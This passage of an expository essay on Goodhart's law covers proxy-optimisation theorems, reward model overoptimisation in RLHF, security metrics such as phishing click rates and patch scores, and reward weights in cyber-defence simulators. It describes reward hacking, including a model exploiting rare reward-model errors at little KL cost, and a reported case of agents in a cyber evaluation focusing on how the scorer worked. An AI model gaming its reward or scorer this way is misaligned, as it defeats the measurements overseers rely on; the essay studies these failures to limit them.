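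One can calculate how wrong the weights have to be in Neth's example, although the theorem does not settle this. Suppose the proxy is *x* + *w* × *y*, where *x* is happiness, *y* is beauty and the correct weight *w* is 1. With a weight of one half, the proxy's optimum has a true value of 6.47, less than 3 per cent below the best possible 6.64. With a weight of one quarter, the true value is 6.00. Beauty disappears completely only when the weight is one nineteenth or less, which leaves a true value of 4.25. Moderate errors lose little value here because each further unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. A limit of *x* + *y* ≤ 5 offers no such protection, because the trade-off is always one for one. If the true value is 2*x* + *y* and the proxy is *x* + 2*y*, maximising the proxy puts everything into *y* and yields a true value of 5, half of the possible 10.

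Cross and colleagues have a more alarming result for worlds with a finite number of states, each with a true value between 0 and 1. Engineers accept a proxy if it gives the correct value for a large enough share of the states. A proxy is catastrophic if maximising it leads to the worst state. If no state has a true value of 1, the engineers can accept a catastrophic proxy if they allow even one wrong value, because a proxy that gives the worst state a score of 1 can be correct for every other state.

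Their example is a railway junction where two trains approach and a program controls two switches.

| Setting of the switches | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is accurate for three of the four settings, but maximising it causes a crash. Cross and colleagues also describe a way to vary the optimisation pressure by making the probability of each setting proportional to e^(*k* × score). When *k* is 0, all four settings are equally likely and the average true value is 0.5. That average falls to 0.26 when *k* is 10 and to less than 0.01 when *k* is 50.

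A junction with ten switches has 1,024 settings. A proxy that gets one setting's value wrong is right for 99.9 per cent of them, but could still be catastrophic if it rates the worst setting highest. A catastrophic proxy needs more errors if some settings are perfect, with a true value of 1, because it has to underrate every one of them as well as overrate the worst.

Much of this depends on worst-case assumptions. The error has to fall on the worst state and be large enough to lift it above all the others. If one of the four settings, chosen at random, instead received a random score between 0 and 1, the chance of a crash would be one in 40, because the error would affect the crash setting one time in four and the score would exceed 0.9 one time in ten. Engineers could also check what score the proxy gives to a crash, but the theorem assumes that they look only at the overall share of wrong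 values. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, and that estimating how likely they are would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce.

Random errors become more dangerous as the number of options grows. If 1 per cent of the 1,024 settings, or about ten, had random scores, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one of those scores exceeded 0.9. If one did, the program would choose a setting because of its error, and on average that setting would be no better than one picked at random.

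### Choosing the highest score

This problem arises whenever someone selects options by a score that contains errors, even if the options don't compete for resources. Suppose the score is the true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). An option with a score of 4 then has an expected true value of 2, because the true value and the error have the same distribution and so each contributes half of the score on average.

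On average, the option with the highest score is therefore worth less than its score. But a higher score still predicts a higher true value. A score of 6, for example, predicts a true value of 3. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. Among the very highest-scoring options, the correlation between score and true value approaches zero, because their scores are nearly the same and the remaining differences are mostly error. But the average true value keeps rising as selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this also holds when the error is correlated with the true value, as long as the true value varies more than the error does.

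The result can change completely if the error has a heavier tail than the true value, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values. If true values follow a standard normal distribution, about one option in 3.5 million has a true value above 5. If the error exceeds 5 in one case in a thousand, nearly every option that scores above 5 does so mainly because of error.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out several cases where the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the proxy's error follows an exponential distribution, stricter selection on the proxy raises the average true value up to a point and then makes no further difference. If the error follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail, the average true value rises and then drops back to what it would be without any selection.

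The drop happens because power-law errors that pass a threshold tend to exceed it by more when the threshold is higher. In one of their cases, errors of at least 10 average about 16.7, and errors of at least 9 average 15. Suppose only options with a score of at least 10 pass. An option with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, so such options average 16.7 when they pass. An option with a true value of 1 needs an error of only 9, so such options average 16 when they pass. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores.

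El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning from this. If *ρ* is the correlation between score and true value over all options, trouble can start when someone keeps only the top-scoring options and their share of the total is below √(1/*ρ*² − 1). That threshold is about half of the options with a correlation of 0.9, and 14 per cent with 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply when the errors are heavy-tailed and the true value has an upper limit. If the true value is heavy-tailed too, the trouble starts much later, and if its tail is heavier than the error's, the score becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring options.

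Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more generally that when a proxy's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of what is selected approaches that of a random pick as selection gets stricter.

Results can be worse when the error depends on the true value. The least qualified job applicants, for instance, may have the most reason to exaggerate. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which large errors mostly occur where the true value is low. As the required score rises, the average true value falls towards zero, its lowest possible level. A lighter tail makes this happen faster, contrary to what the independent case would suggest. Doubling the required score cuts the average true value to a quarter with one setting of the tail, and to a sixteenth with a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct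 a case in which the true value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value.

A small simulation models a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what she has already seen. The score underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 values of the setting that controls how quickly the recommendations change, the correlation between score and true value was 0.8. The highest score, 61,099, came at a setting of 0.19, where the true value was only 986. The highest true value, 56,539, came at a nearby setting of 0.31. The simulation isn't presented as evidence about real recommendation systems, but it shows how a score can have what most people would consider a good correlation with true value and still be badly wrong at the setting that maximises the score.

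### Reward models

The best-known experiment on maximising a proxy uses language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, using the score as a proxy for people's judgement.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested how optimising a proxy affects the value it stands for. Because human judgements are expensive to collect, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true value. They trained other reward models on its labels to serve as proxies, then optimised answers to score well on those proxies. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score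 rose and then fell.

One of their methods was to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. The gain in the true score then followed the formula

gain = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

where *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data and *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gain is largest at *d* = *α* / 2*β* and is gone at twice that distance. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the problem.

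Developers commonly add a penalty for KL divergence to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, so the penalty may not help. For example, a model could give its normal answers almost always, but one time in a million give an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores at ten million. Its average reward would rise by about 10, although its behaviour would hardly have changed and its answers would be no more useful. If the reward model's error instead has a light tail and is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

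They then tested two open-source reward models, using up to 30,000 pieces of text per test. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extremely high rewards and found little. Using the best text they found for 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, while greatly increasing KL divergence.

This result seems to conflict with Gao's experiment. The theory predicts that the true score should keep rising if the errors have light tails, but Gao and his colleagues saw it fall. The two studies used different reward models, so there may be no conflict. A more likely explanation, which Kwa and colleagues also suspect, is that the errors are not independent of the true value. As training continues, the model produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model may be wrong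 about them in a consistent direction. Light-tailed errors are therefore not enough to show that a reward model is safe to optimise.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a different measure of divergence limits heavy-tailed rewards better than KL divergence does. The experiments used rewards deliberately made heavy-tailed and text designed to fool the reward model, so they don't establish how often heavy tails arise in ordinary training.

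Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that harmful over-optimisation is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation, because the conditions for avoiding it are narrow. They add that training never produces a system that satisfies its objective exactly, so there would be a gap to exploit even if the objective were right. The theorems do show that the favourable conditions are restrictive, but calling harm the default also requires knowing how often real errors have heavy tails or depend on the true value in a harmful way, which the theorems don't show. The paper's claim that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful is better supported, since finding that point would require measuring the true value.

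### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant's paper on variants of Goodhart's law sorts these failures into four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error | A score of 4 predicts a true value of 2 |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down at extreme values | More happiness goes with more total value until resources run out |
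| Causal | The proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal | Restricting the sale of wedding rings leaves the birth rate unchanged |
| Adversarial | Other people respond to the proxy in pursuit of their own aims | Job applicants fill their CVs with words that a screening program looks for |

Each failure mechanism requires different evidence to detect. To check for regressional failure, one can measure how much of the score is error, for example by scoring the same options twice. This measurement would not reveal an extremal failure, because past data contain few extreme cases. To find out whether a proxy causally affects the goal, one has to change the proxy and see whether the goal changes too.

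Adversarial failure is the hardest kind to predict from past data, because it may begin only once people learn what the proxy is. In the formal models above, nobody deliberately causes the proxy's errors, but an intruder who knows how a security program scores alerts can cause errors in those scores on purpose.

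## Security metrics as targets, for organisations and automated defenders

Nobody can directly observe how safe a network is, because a quiet month may mean no one attacked or no one noticed an attack. Security managers therefore report things they can count, such as clicks on fake phishing emails, patched software flaws and closed alerts. All three are proxies, and each can improve while the risk stays the same. The reward functions used to train automated network defenders have a similar problem. Researchers have published the exact reward weights for some of these defenders, along with the behaviour that followed.

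### Phishing tests

Many organisations send simulated phishing emails to their own staff, and those who click the link usually land on a page that explains how to recognise such emails. The organisations record the click rate, which is the percentage of recipients who click. This rate doesn't reflect how convincing each email was, so a company can lower it by sending less convincing ones.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. The centre sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email in each of eight months of 2023, using ten different emails in all. It randomly assigned the employees to five groups. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page, while those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page. The training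 gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for, and was either a static page or an interactive exercise. The order of the emails varied within each group.

Across the ten emails, trained employees' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points below the control group's rate of about 13.8 per cent. After adjusting for differences such as the email, the month and each person's earlier clicks, Ho and colleagues estimate that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.0 to 13.7).

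The choice of email affected click rates much more than training did. A message about recipients' Outlook passwords drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of them, compared with 30.8 per cent for one about vacation policy. A security team that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December could report a fall of 29 percentage points, about 17 times the average effect of training, even if nobody had learned anything.

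Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, ran a similar study with 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm. They rated each email on a difficulty scale from the US standards institute, NIST. The click rate was 7.0 per cent for easy emails and 15.0 per cent for hard ones, and training had no significant effect. A company could use such a scale to adjust its click rate for difficulty. But managers whose bonuses depend on the adjusted rate would have a reason to pick emails that are easier to spot than their rating suggests.

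Organisations also report how many staff have completed their annual security training. At UC San Diego Health, an average of 83.7 per cent were up to date when the emails arrived. Employees who had completed the training within the past month clicked about as often as those who were more than a year behind. This comparison was not randomised, but it gives no reason to expect that raising the completion rate to 100 per cent would reduce clicks.

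The effects may be small because people hardly looked at the material. More than half of the sessions on the training pages shown after a click ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. A manager might respond by making completion a target. Employees who had completed an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking later than those who had left theirs unfinished, but careful people may be more likely to finish an exercise. With static pages, each further completed session was associated with 18.5 per cent higher odds of clicking, perhaps because only people who click often can complete several sessions.

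The tests may also lower the click rate for a while. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that this kind of training works mainly as a periodic reminder of the threat, and that employees rarely read its content. If so, a low click rate measured during monthly tests may not last once the reminders stop.

Even a lasting fall in the click rate may make little difference to an attacker who needs only one victim. At a company with 1,000 employees, a click rate of 12 per cent gives the attacker about 120 clicks, and 1.8 per cent still gives about 18. Monthly rates also understate how many employees click eventually. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7 per cent of employees clicked in the first month, but by the eighth month 56 per cent had clicked at least once.

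Other measures cover some of what the click rate omits. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021) lists several, including the share of employees who report a phishing email and the share who report a legitimate one by mistake. An employee who reported every message without reading it would have a perfect record on clicks and on reported phishing, but her reports would give the security team no useful information. A test that contains only fake phishing emails can't reveal this behaviour, so the company has to include legitimate emails too.

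The timing of reports also matters because an early report may let the security team block the link before anyone clicks. Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click in 36 to 55 per cent of campaigns, and that training did not significantly improve that rate. None of these measures includes the time staff spend on training, although Herley's estimates suggest that this time can be worth more than the losses it prevents.

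### Patching by severity or by likelihood

A company may have thousands of known flaws in its software, and it often reports the percentage it has patched. This percentage gives every flaw equal weight. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws and attackers will use 20 of them. A team that patches the 900 easiest can report 90 per cent while all 20 remain open. This is a realistic danger if the hardest flaws to patch are on machines the company can't easily take offline, such as those running its order system. The percentage also leaves out the harm a bad update can do, as in the CrowdStrike outage.

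Many teams rank security flaws by a score and patch the highest first. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) compares the two best-known scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, based on characteristics of the flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses machine learning to estimate the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, and its scores change daily as new information arrives.

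In the expected-loss formula *p* × *L*, EPSS is an estimate related to *p*, and CVSS is a rough guide to *L*. For example, one flaw might have a severity of 9.8 and a 0.1 per cent chance of exploitation, and another a severity of 6.5 and a 20 per cent chance. The first flaw ranks higher by severity, but if loss were proportional to the severity score (a crude assumption), the second flaw's expected loss would be more than a hundred times as large.

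Researchers compare these rankings on efficiency (the proportion of patched flaws that attackers exploit) and coverage (the proportion of exploited flaws that the team patches). Suppose attackers exploit 500 of 10,000 flaws, and a team patches 1,000, including 300 of the exploited ones. Its efficiency is 30 per cent and its coverage is 60 per cent. Either figure alone would be a poor target, because a team could get full coverage by patching everything, at great expense, or high efficiency by patching only one flaw that attackers already exploit widely.

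*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) cites research in which EPSS did significantly better than CVSS on both measures. One likely reason, given in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), is that CVSS in practice uses little information about whether attackers exploit a flaw. The latest version of CVSS adds a measure of how mature the available attack code is, but few organisations have adopted that version.

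EPSS also misses important flaws. *FORGE* (2026) cites a study by Parla which found that EPSS scores are often low or unavailable when severe flaws are added to the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. EPSS considers whether attack code exists but does not check that it works. CISA's list is based on stronger evidence, but *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* counts only 1,513 flaws on it.

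The evidence therefore supports using likelihood of exploitation, rather than severity alone, to decide what to patch first. It gives less support to a fixed target, such as patching every flaw with an EPSS score above 10 per cent within a week. A team could meet that target and still be exposed to a flaw whose score rises only after the first attacks. If many companies adopted the same cut-off, attackers would also have a reason to look for usable flaws below it. EPSS predicts exploitation anywhere in the world, so each company still has to judge what an intruder could reach on its own machines.

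### Closed alerts

The number of alerts a team closes does not measure whether its decisions were right. Suppose a thousand alerts arrive each day and one of them is real. A program that marks every alert as harmless within a second closes all thousand and is correct 99.9 per cent of the time, but it misses every intruder. A target for the average time to close an alert would reward the same behaviour.

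Human analysts can improve the count in less obvious ways, such as closing the easy alerts first and leaving the puzzling ones, which may be more likely to be real. An engineer who has to keep the queue short can raise the detector's cut-off so that fewer alerts arrive, and an intrusion that triggers no alert does not affect the count.

Counting confirmed intrusions instead doesn't solve the problem, because a team that finds none may be well protected or may be missing them. A company can measure misses directly by planting simulated intrusions and recording how many the team finds. But planted intrusions may be easier to find than real ones, so the company again has to control how hard the test is.

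### The weights in CAGE 2

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train programs to defend networks. The program tries actions in a simulated network, receives a reward or penalty after each step, and learns to choose actions that bring a higher total reward.

One of the most popular simulators is CAGE 2, the second challenge in a series called the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation. Its network has 13 machines, or hosts, in three parts. An intruder trying to disrupt the operational server starts on ordinary users' hosts and has to break into the enterprise part before reaching it. The defending program can look for intruders, remove malicious software, set up decoys, or restore a host, which cleans it completely but interrupts the people using it.

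Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, set out the penalties and criticise the exchange rates they imply.

| Event in one step | Penalty | Equivalent number of restores |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder controls a user host | 0.1 | One tenth |
| An intruder controls an enterprise host or the operational server | 1 | One |
| An intruder disrupts the operational server (an impact) | 10 | Ten |
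| The defender restores a host | 1 | One |

Restoring a host carries the same penalty as leaving an intruder on a user host for ten steps. Counting only the penalty for that host, restoring it is worthwhile only if the intruder then stays out for more than ten steps. The simulations last 100 steps, so a defender that leaves an intruder on one user host throughout loses 10 points, the same as for one impact on the operational server. A company whose server controls a production line would probably not consider the two equally bad.

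Bates and colleagues object that an enterprise host and the operational server have the same penalty, although an intruder on the server is much closer to causing an impact. This may not be a mistake, because a program that learned perfectly would maximise its total reward over all the steps and so would already account for the later impact. Adding a penalty for being close to an impact could count the same harm twice. But training is imperfect, and a program may respond more to immediate penalties than to distant consequences.

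Consistent with this concern, a program trained on the CAGE 2 penalties restored enterprise hosts about 57 times and user hosts about 16 times in 100 steps. Intruders have to pass through the user hosts first, so defending those hosts more actively might have kept intruders away from the servers.

### Simple rewards and complex ones

Bates and colleagues tested whether much simpler reward functions would produce better defenders. They used two simulators. Yawning Titan simulates an abstract network, which they arranged as a chain of 2 to 50 machines, or nodes. MiniCAGE is a faster version of CAGE 2 with some bugs removed. For each reward function and network setting, they trained 25 defenders independently and tested each in 1,000 simulated attacks.

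Comparing programs trained on different rewards requires a measure that does not depend on any of those rewards. In these simulators, the attacker and defender take turns within each step, and the reward is calculated only at the end. It therefore does not count a breach if the defender restores the node before the step ends. The ground-truth score is the number of breached nodes in the middle of the step or at the end, whichever is larger. With three breached nodes in the middle and two at the end, the score is 3. The table shows the average score per step under the main training method. Lower scores are better because they mean fewer breached nodes.

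| Reward per step in Yawning Titan | Score in Yawning Titan | Score for its counterpart in MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if there are no breached nodes | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| +1 if there are none, −1 if all nodes are breached | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| −1 for each breached node | 6.29 | Not tested |
| −1 for each breached node, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 (CAGE 2's own penalties) |
| −1 if all nodes are breached | 10.29 | 2.77 |

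In MiniCAGE, the positive reward also requires that the intruder is still in the user part of the network, and the simple penalty applies when the intruder disrupts the operational server.

The two rewards that include a bonus for a clean network did best in both simulators. In Yawning Titan's 50-node network, with the attacker moving first, both produced the best possible defence in all 25 training runs, while neither of the rewards that count every breached node did so in any run. The advantage was much smaller in MiniCAGE, where the simplest reward scored about 8 per cent better than the CAGE 2 penalties and the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap slightly (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51).

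The worst reward was the one that responded only to complete breaches. As a program trained on it improves, these breaches become rarer, so the program receives less information about how to improve further. A company that judged its security staff only by the number of major breaches would have a similar problem, because most years would give it no information.

The results also depended on the training method. When Bates and colleagues repeated the Yawning Titan tests with another common method, and the defender moved first, the plain penalty for each breached node did best. It scored 0.77 (lower is better), compared with 1.25 for the reward that combined a bonus with a penalty and 2.12 for the bonus alone.

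The large gap in Yawning Titan seems to come from how easily the programs learned rather than from wrong weights. When the attacker moved first, programs trained on the simple bonus restored a node at every step and finished every step with a clean network. The complex reward subtracts 0.5 for each restore, so the same behaviour would have lost 50 points over 100 steps. The programs trained on the complex reward lost about 658 points on average, so they failed to find behaviour that their own reward function would have scored far higher. This is the opposite of the proxy failures in the theorems, where successfully optimising the proxy causes the harm.

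Bates and colleagues also report that programs trained on simple rewards used disruptive actions sparingly, even though these rewards include no penalty for them. In MiniCAGE, programs trained on the simplest reward restored hosts about 66 times in 100 steps, compared with 86 times for those trained on CAGE 2's penalties. But in Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, programs trained on the simplest reward restored hosts 100 times, compared with 81 for those trained on the complex reward. If every restore interrupts someone's work, a program that restores a machine at every step could be expensive, and its reward would not discourage this.

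They acknowledge that simple rewards work partly because each simulation starts with a clean network. The program receives the bonus from the beginning and only has to learn how to keep it. If the program had to search for a rare success, it might never receive the bonus.

### Fewer breaches or fewer impacts

The ground-truth score has its own value weights. It gives a receptionist's computer the same weight as the operational server, and it does not penalise the defender's actions. Other measures from MiniCAGE lead to a different assessment of the simplest reward and CAGE 2's own penalties.

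| Average in MiniCAGE | Simplest reward | CAGE 2's penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Breached hosts per step | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Breached hosts per step, worst 5 per cent | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Privileged access to user hosts, per episode | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Privileged access to enterprise hosts, per episode | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access to the operational server, per episode | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Impacts on the operational server, per episode | 0.28 | 0.03 |

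Programs trained on the simplest reward kept intruders mostly on the user hosts but allowed about nine times as many impacts. They also did worse on the measure in the second row, a form of conditional value at risk. Programs trained on CAGE 2's penalties let intruders into more important parts of the network but usually stopped them from disrupting the server.

Which defender is better depends on how bad an impact is compared with a case of privileged access. The defender trained with the simplest reward had about 11.8 fewer cases of privileged access per episode and 0.25 more impacts. If all cases of access count the same, it is better only when an impact is less than about 47 times as bad as one case of access. A law firm with confidential files on its enterprise hosts might accept the extra impacts, but a power company would probably prefer the defender that kept the operational server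 running.

Bates and colleagues suggest that the best way to protect the server in the simulation may be to sacrifice enterprise hosts and keep the attacker stuck near his target, but they consider this untenable in practice. Their view is reasonable for most companies, because an intruder with privileged access to a server could steal data instead of disrupting the server. But this is a judgement about which harms matter more, and the ground-truth score can't settle it.

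Even under CAGE 2's own penalties, which training reward does better depends on whether average or median losses are compared. Programs trained on the simplest reward lost an average of 1.37 points per step, compared with 0.99 for programs trained on the penalties themselves. Their median loss was slightly lower, at 0.97 compared with 1.09, but a few very bad results raised their average. An organisation that could not survive such a result would care more about the average, or about the worst cases, than about the median.

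The published counts of access, impacts and restores account for only part of these losses. For the simplest reward, multiplying the counts by the CAGE 2 penalties gives about 0.73 points per step, roughly half the reported average. The counts may therefore leave out some of the worst training runs, in which case 0.28 would understate how often impacts happened.

### A missing charge in CAGE 4

CAGE 4, a later challenge in the series, uses a larger network and a team of defending programs. Its reward function deducts points when simulated users lose work or can't reach a service, and when the attacker causes an impact. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the simulator in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* and found that it also deducts one point each time the team orders a restore, a penalty missing from the reward tables in the challenge's instructions.

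Rice and colleagues tested the two defenders that other researchers use as baselines, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, on the same 100 simulated episodes. The table breaks down the points each defender lost per episode.

| Average points lost per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for restores | 77.46 | 37.20 | 40.26 |
| Everything else | 109.86 | 99.23 | 10.63 |
| Total | 187.32 | 136.43 | 50.89 |

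The charge makes up 41.4 per cent of KEEP's loss and about four fifths of the gap between the two defenders, so most of the gap exists because H-MARL orders fewer restores. Someone who knew only the published reward tables might conclude that H-MARL protects users and services much better than KEEP.

A penalty for restoring a host is sensible in itself, since a restore interrupts whoever is using the machine. The simulator's code describes it as a flat penalty for that downtime, and the paper that introduced H-MARL mentions that restoring is costly. But people compare total scores without knowing the weight of this penalty. Rice and colleagues call their calculation an accounting split because it does not show why KEEP restores more often or how either program would behave without the penalty. If KEEP's extra restores prevented other losses, removing them would increase the figures in the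 second row of the table.

The penalty for restores can also change a score even when the network is defended equally well. In CAGE 4, a restore takes five steps, and the simulator ignores any order a defending program gives while its last action is still running. It still deducts one point if the ignored order was a restore. Both reference defenders avoid this by checking whether they are busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in H-MARL, its loss more than doubled, growing by 145.98 points per episode, although the simulator carried out exactly the same actions.

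A hand-written rule shows the same effect. By the standard KEEP's developers use, 65.2 per cent of the rule's restores were correct, compared with 45.6 per cent of KEEP's. The rule also recovered more than KEEP. But when it gave orders without waiting for earlier actions to finish, it scored 333 points worse than KEEP, almost entirely because of the charge.

The restore charge's share of the total loss also depends on the attacker. Rice and colleagues built a more aggressive attacker that concentrates on causing impacts. It raised KEEP's loss to 1,115.65 points and H-MARL's to 842.76, and the restore charge made up only 6.6 and 4.9 per cent of those losses, respectively. The charge may therefore hardly matter in a severe attack, even if it accounts for most of the difference between defenders in a mild test.

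Chance also affects the scores. The official test fixes the random features of the network but not KEEP's own choices, which are partly random. Two runs of KEEP over the same 100 episodes differed by as much as 14.9 points, while the first and second entries on the public leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. If those entries vary as much as KEEP does, the winner may have had a luckier run, which is the problem with selecting the highest score when scores contain errors.

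These results come from simulations, and Rice and colleagues know of no defender in real use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. The scores matter because they are the main evidence that such a defender could work. A company that chose one by its CAGE 4 score would also accept the penalty the simulator assigns to a restore, probably without knowing it existed.

### Ordinary users in the simulation

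A defender can also perform well in a simulation because the simulation has no ordinary users. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that without simulated users, a program may learn to stop attackers in ways that significantly disrupt normal traffic. Their guidance is based on a workshop of 25 experts from universities, industry and government.

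There are two reasons to expect this. If no users are present, blocking a connection or taking a machine offline carries no penalty unless the designers add one by hand. Without users, there are also no false alarms. The attacker causes every unusual event, so the program can safely treat anything unusual as an attack. On a real network where only one alert in a thousand comes from an attack, the same program could spend most of its time disconnecting innocent users.

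The experiments with simple rewards did not fully test this danger. Yawning Titan normally includes an action that isolates a node, with a penalty of 10, but the defenders in Bates and colleagues' study could only scan, restore and, in some tests, place decoys. A program that received a bonus for a clean network and could isolate nodes might learn to disconnect all of them, which would earn it a high score but make the network useless.

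Hicks and colleagues recommend simulating users whose behaviour is as varied as that of real ones, if possible based on records from actual networks. The simulated users should do harmless things that look suspicious, so that the defender has to distinguish these from attacks. The simulation can then show the harm caused by false alarms, but it doesn't determine how much weight that harm should get. CAGE 4 simulates users and penalises the loss of their work, but its designers still had to choose the size of each penalty.

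The guidance also favours simple rewards tied closely to the goal of the defence. Hicks and Bates are the guidance's first two authors and also wrote the Yawning Titan and MiniCAGE study with one other author, so the guidance isn't independent support for that study's results.

Hicks and colleagues advise against judging an automated defender only by its average reward, because that measures how well the defender maximised the reward function, not whether the function was right. They cite Goodhart's law and recommend recording what happens on the network, such as which hosts attackers reach and where the defender intervenes. These records help only if the defender can't influence them. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that agents in a cyber evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked.

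## Ways to limit the damage from a wrong objective

Careful records can show that a program has the wrong objective, but perhaps only after it has done harm. Several methods can limit that harm before the objective is corrected. Each reduces performance somewhat and depends on something the company may not have, such as a safe set of examples for the program to copy.

### Fixed limits and shadow prices

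A company that can't agree on a value weight for breaches can set a limit instead. It might tell its program to keep the servers running as much as possible while allowing at most four breaches a year. Nobody has to decide how many hours of service a breach is worth, although the limit still implies a number.

Suppose that with *h* hours of isolation a year, the company can expect 400/*h* breaches. Keeping the expected number to four takes 100 hours. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add a charge *λ*, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each breach above the limit *k*, and to minimise

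*h* + *λ* × (400/*h* − *k*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *h* to zero gives *λ* = *h*²/400, which is 25 when *h* is 100. A program with no limit that counted each breach as 25 hours of downtime would therefore make the same choice. This value of *λ* is the limit's shadow price, the rate at which service hours increase as the company relaxes the limit slightly. A limit of two breaches takes 200 hours and has a shadow price of 100, so a committee that halves the limit to two for safety quadruples the weight on each breach, perhaps without knowing it.

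Limits and weights lead to different behaviour when conditions change. If attacks double, keeping to four breaches takes 200 hours of isolation, and the shadow price rises to 50. A program with a fixed weight of 25 would isolate servers for only 141 hours and allow about 5.7 breaches. If attacks became so rare that the company expected only three breaches without any isolation, the shadow price would be zero. A program with only the four-breach limit would then do nothing to prevent those three, even if very little isolation would be enough.

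Some limits lead to choices that no single weight would produce. Suppose the company has only three policies: no isolation and ten breaches, 60 hours of isolation and five breaches, or 100 hours and none. A limit of five breaches selects the middle policy, but no fixed weight per breach would, because the middle policy beats the first only if a breach is worth more than 12 hours, and beats the last only if it is worth less than 8. The limit makes sense if the tenth breach does more harm than the first, which a fixed weight can't represent.

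The company also has to specify how strictly the limit applies. If breaches happen independently and average four a year, more than four will occur in about 37 per cent of years. Staying within the limit in 95 per cent of years requires an average of about two, which takes roughly twice as many hours of isolation. The number of recorded breaches is still a proxy, and a program that controls the detector could keep it low by recording fewer of them.

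### Quantilisers

A program that maximises a proxy may choose an action whose score is high only because of an error. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a less extreme rule. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a program that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash.

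Taylor's quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as experienced engineers' responses to past alerts. It ranks those actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* at 1 per cent, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was for the engineers, so the expected harm is at most 100 times theirs. If one in a million of the engineers' responses would cause a disaster, the quantiliser's risk of causing one is at most one in ten thousand, even if the proxy ranks every disastrous action at the top.

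The guarantee depends on the quality of the trusted distribution. If 1 per cent of the engineers' responses are disastrous, the top 1 per cent may all be disastrous, and the bound on the chance of disaster rises to 100 per cent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their errors. The bound also applies to each choice separately. At a thousand alerts a day, a risk of one in ten thousand per alert adds up to almost a 10 per cent chance of disaster every day.

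Lowering *q* raises the score, but by less each time. The table assumes that the trusted actions' scores follow a normal distribution.

| Fraction *q* | Largest possible increase in expected harm | Average score, in standard deviations above the trusted average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent (plain imitation) | None | 0 |
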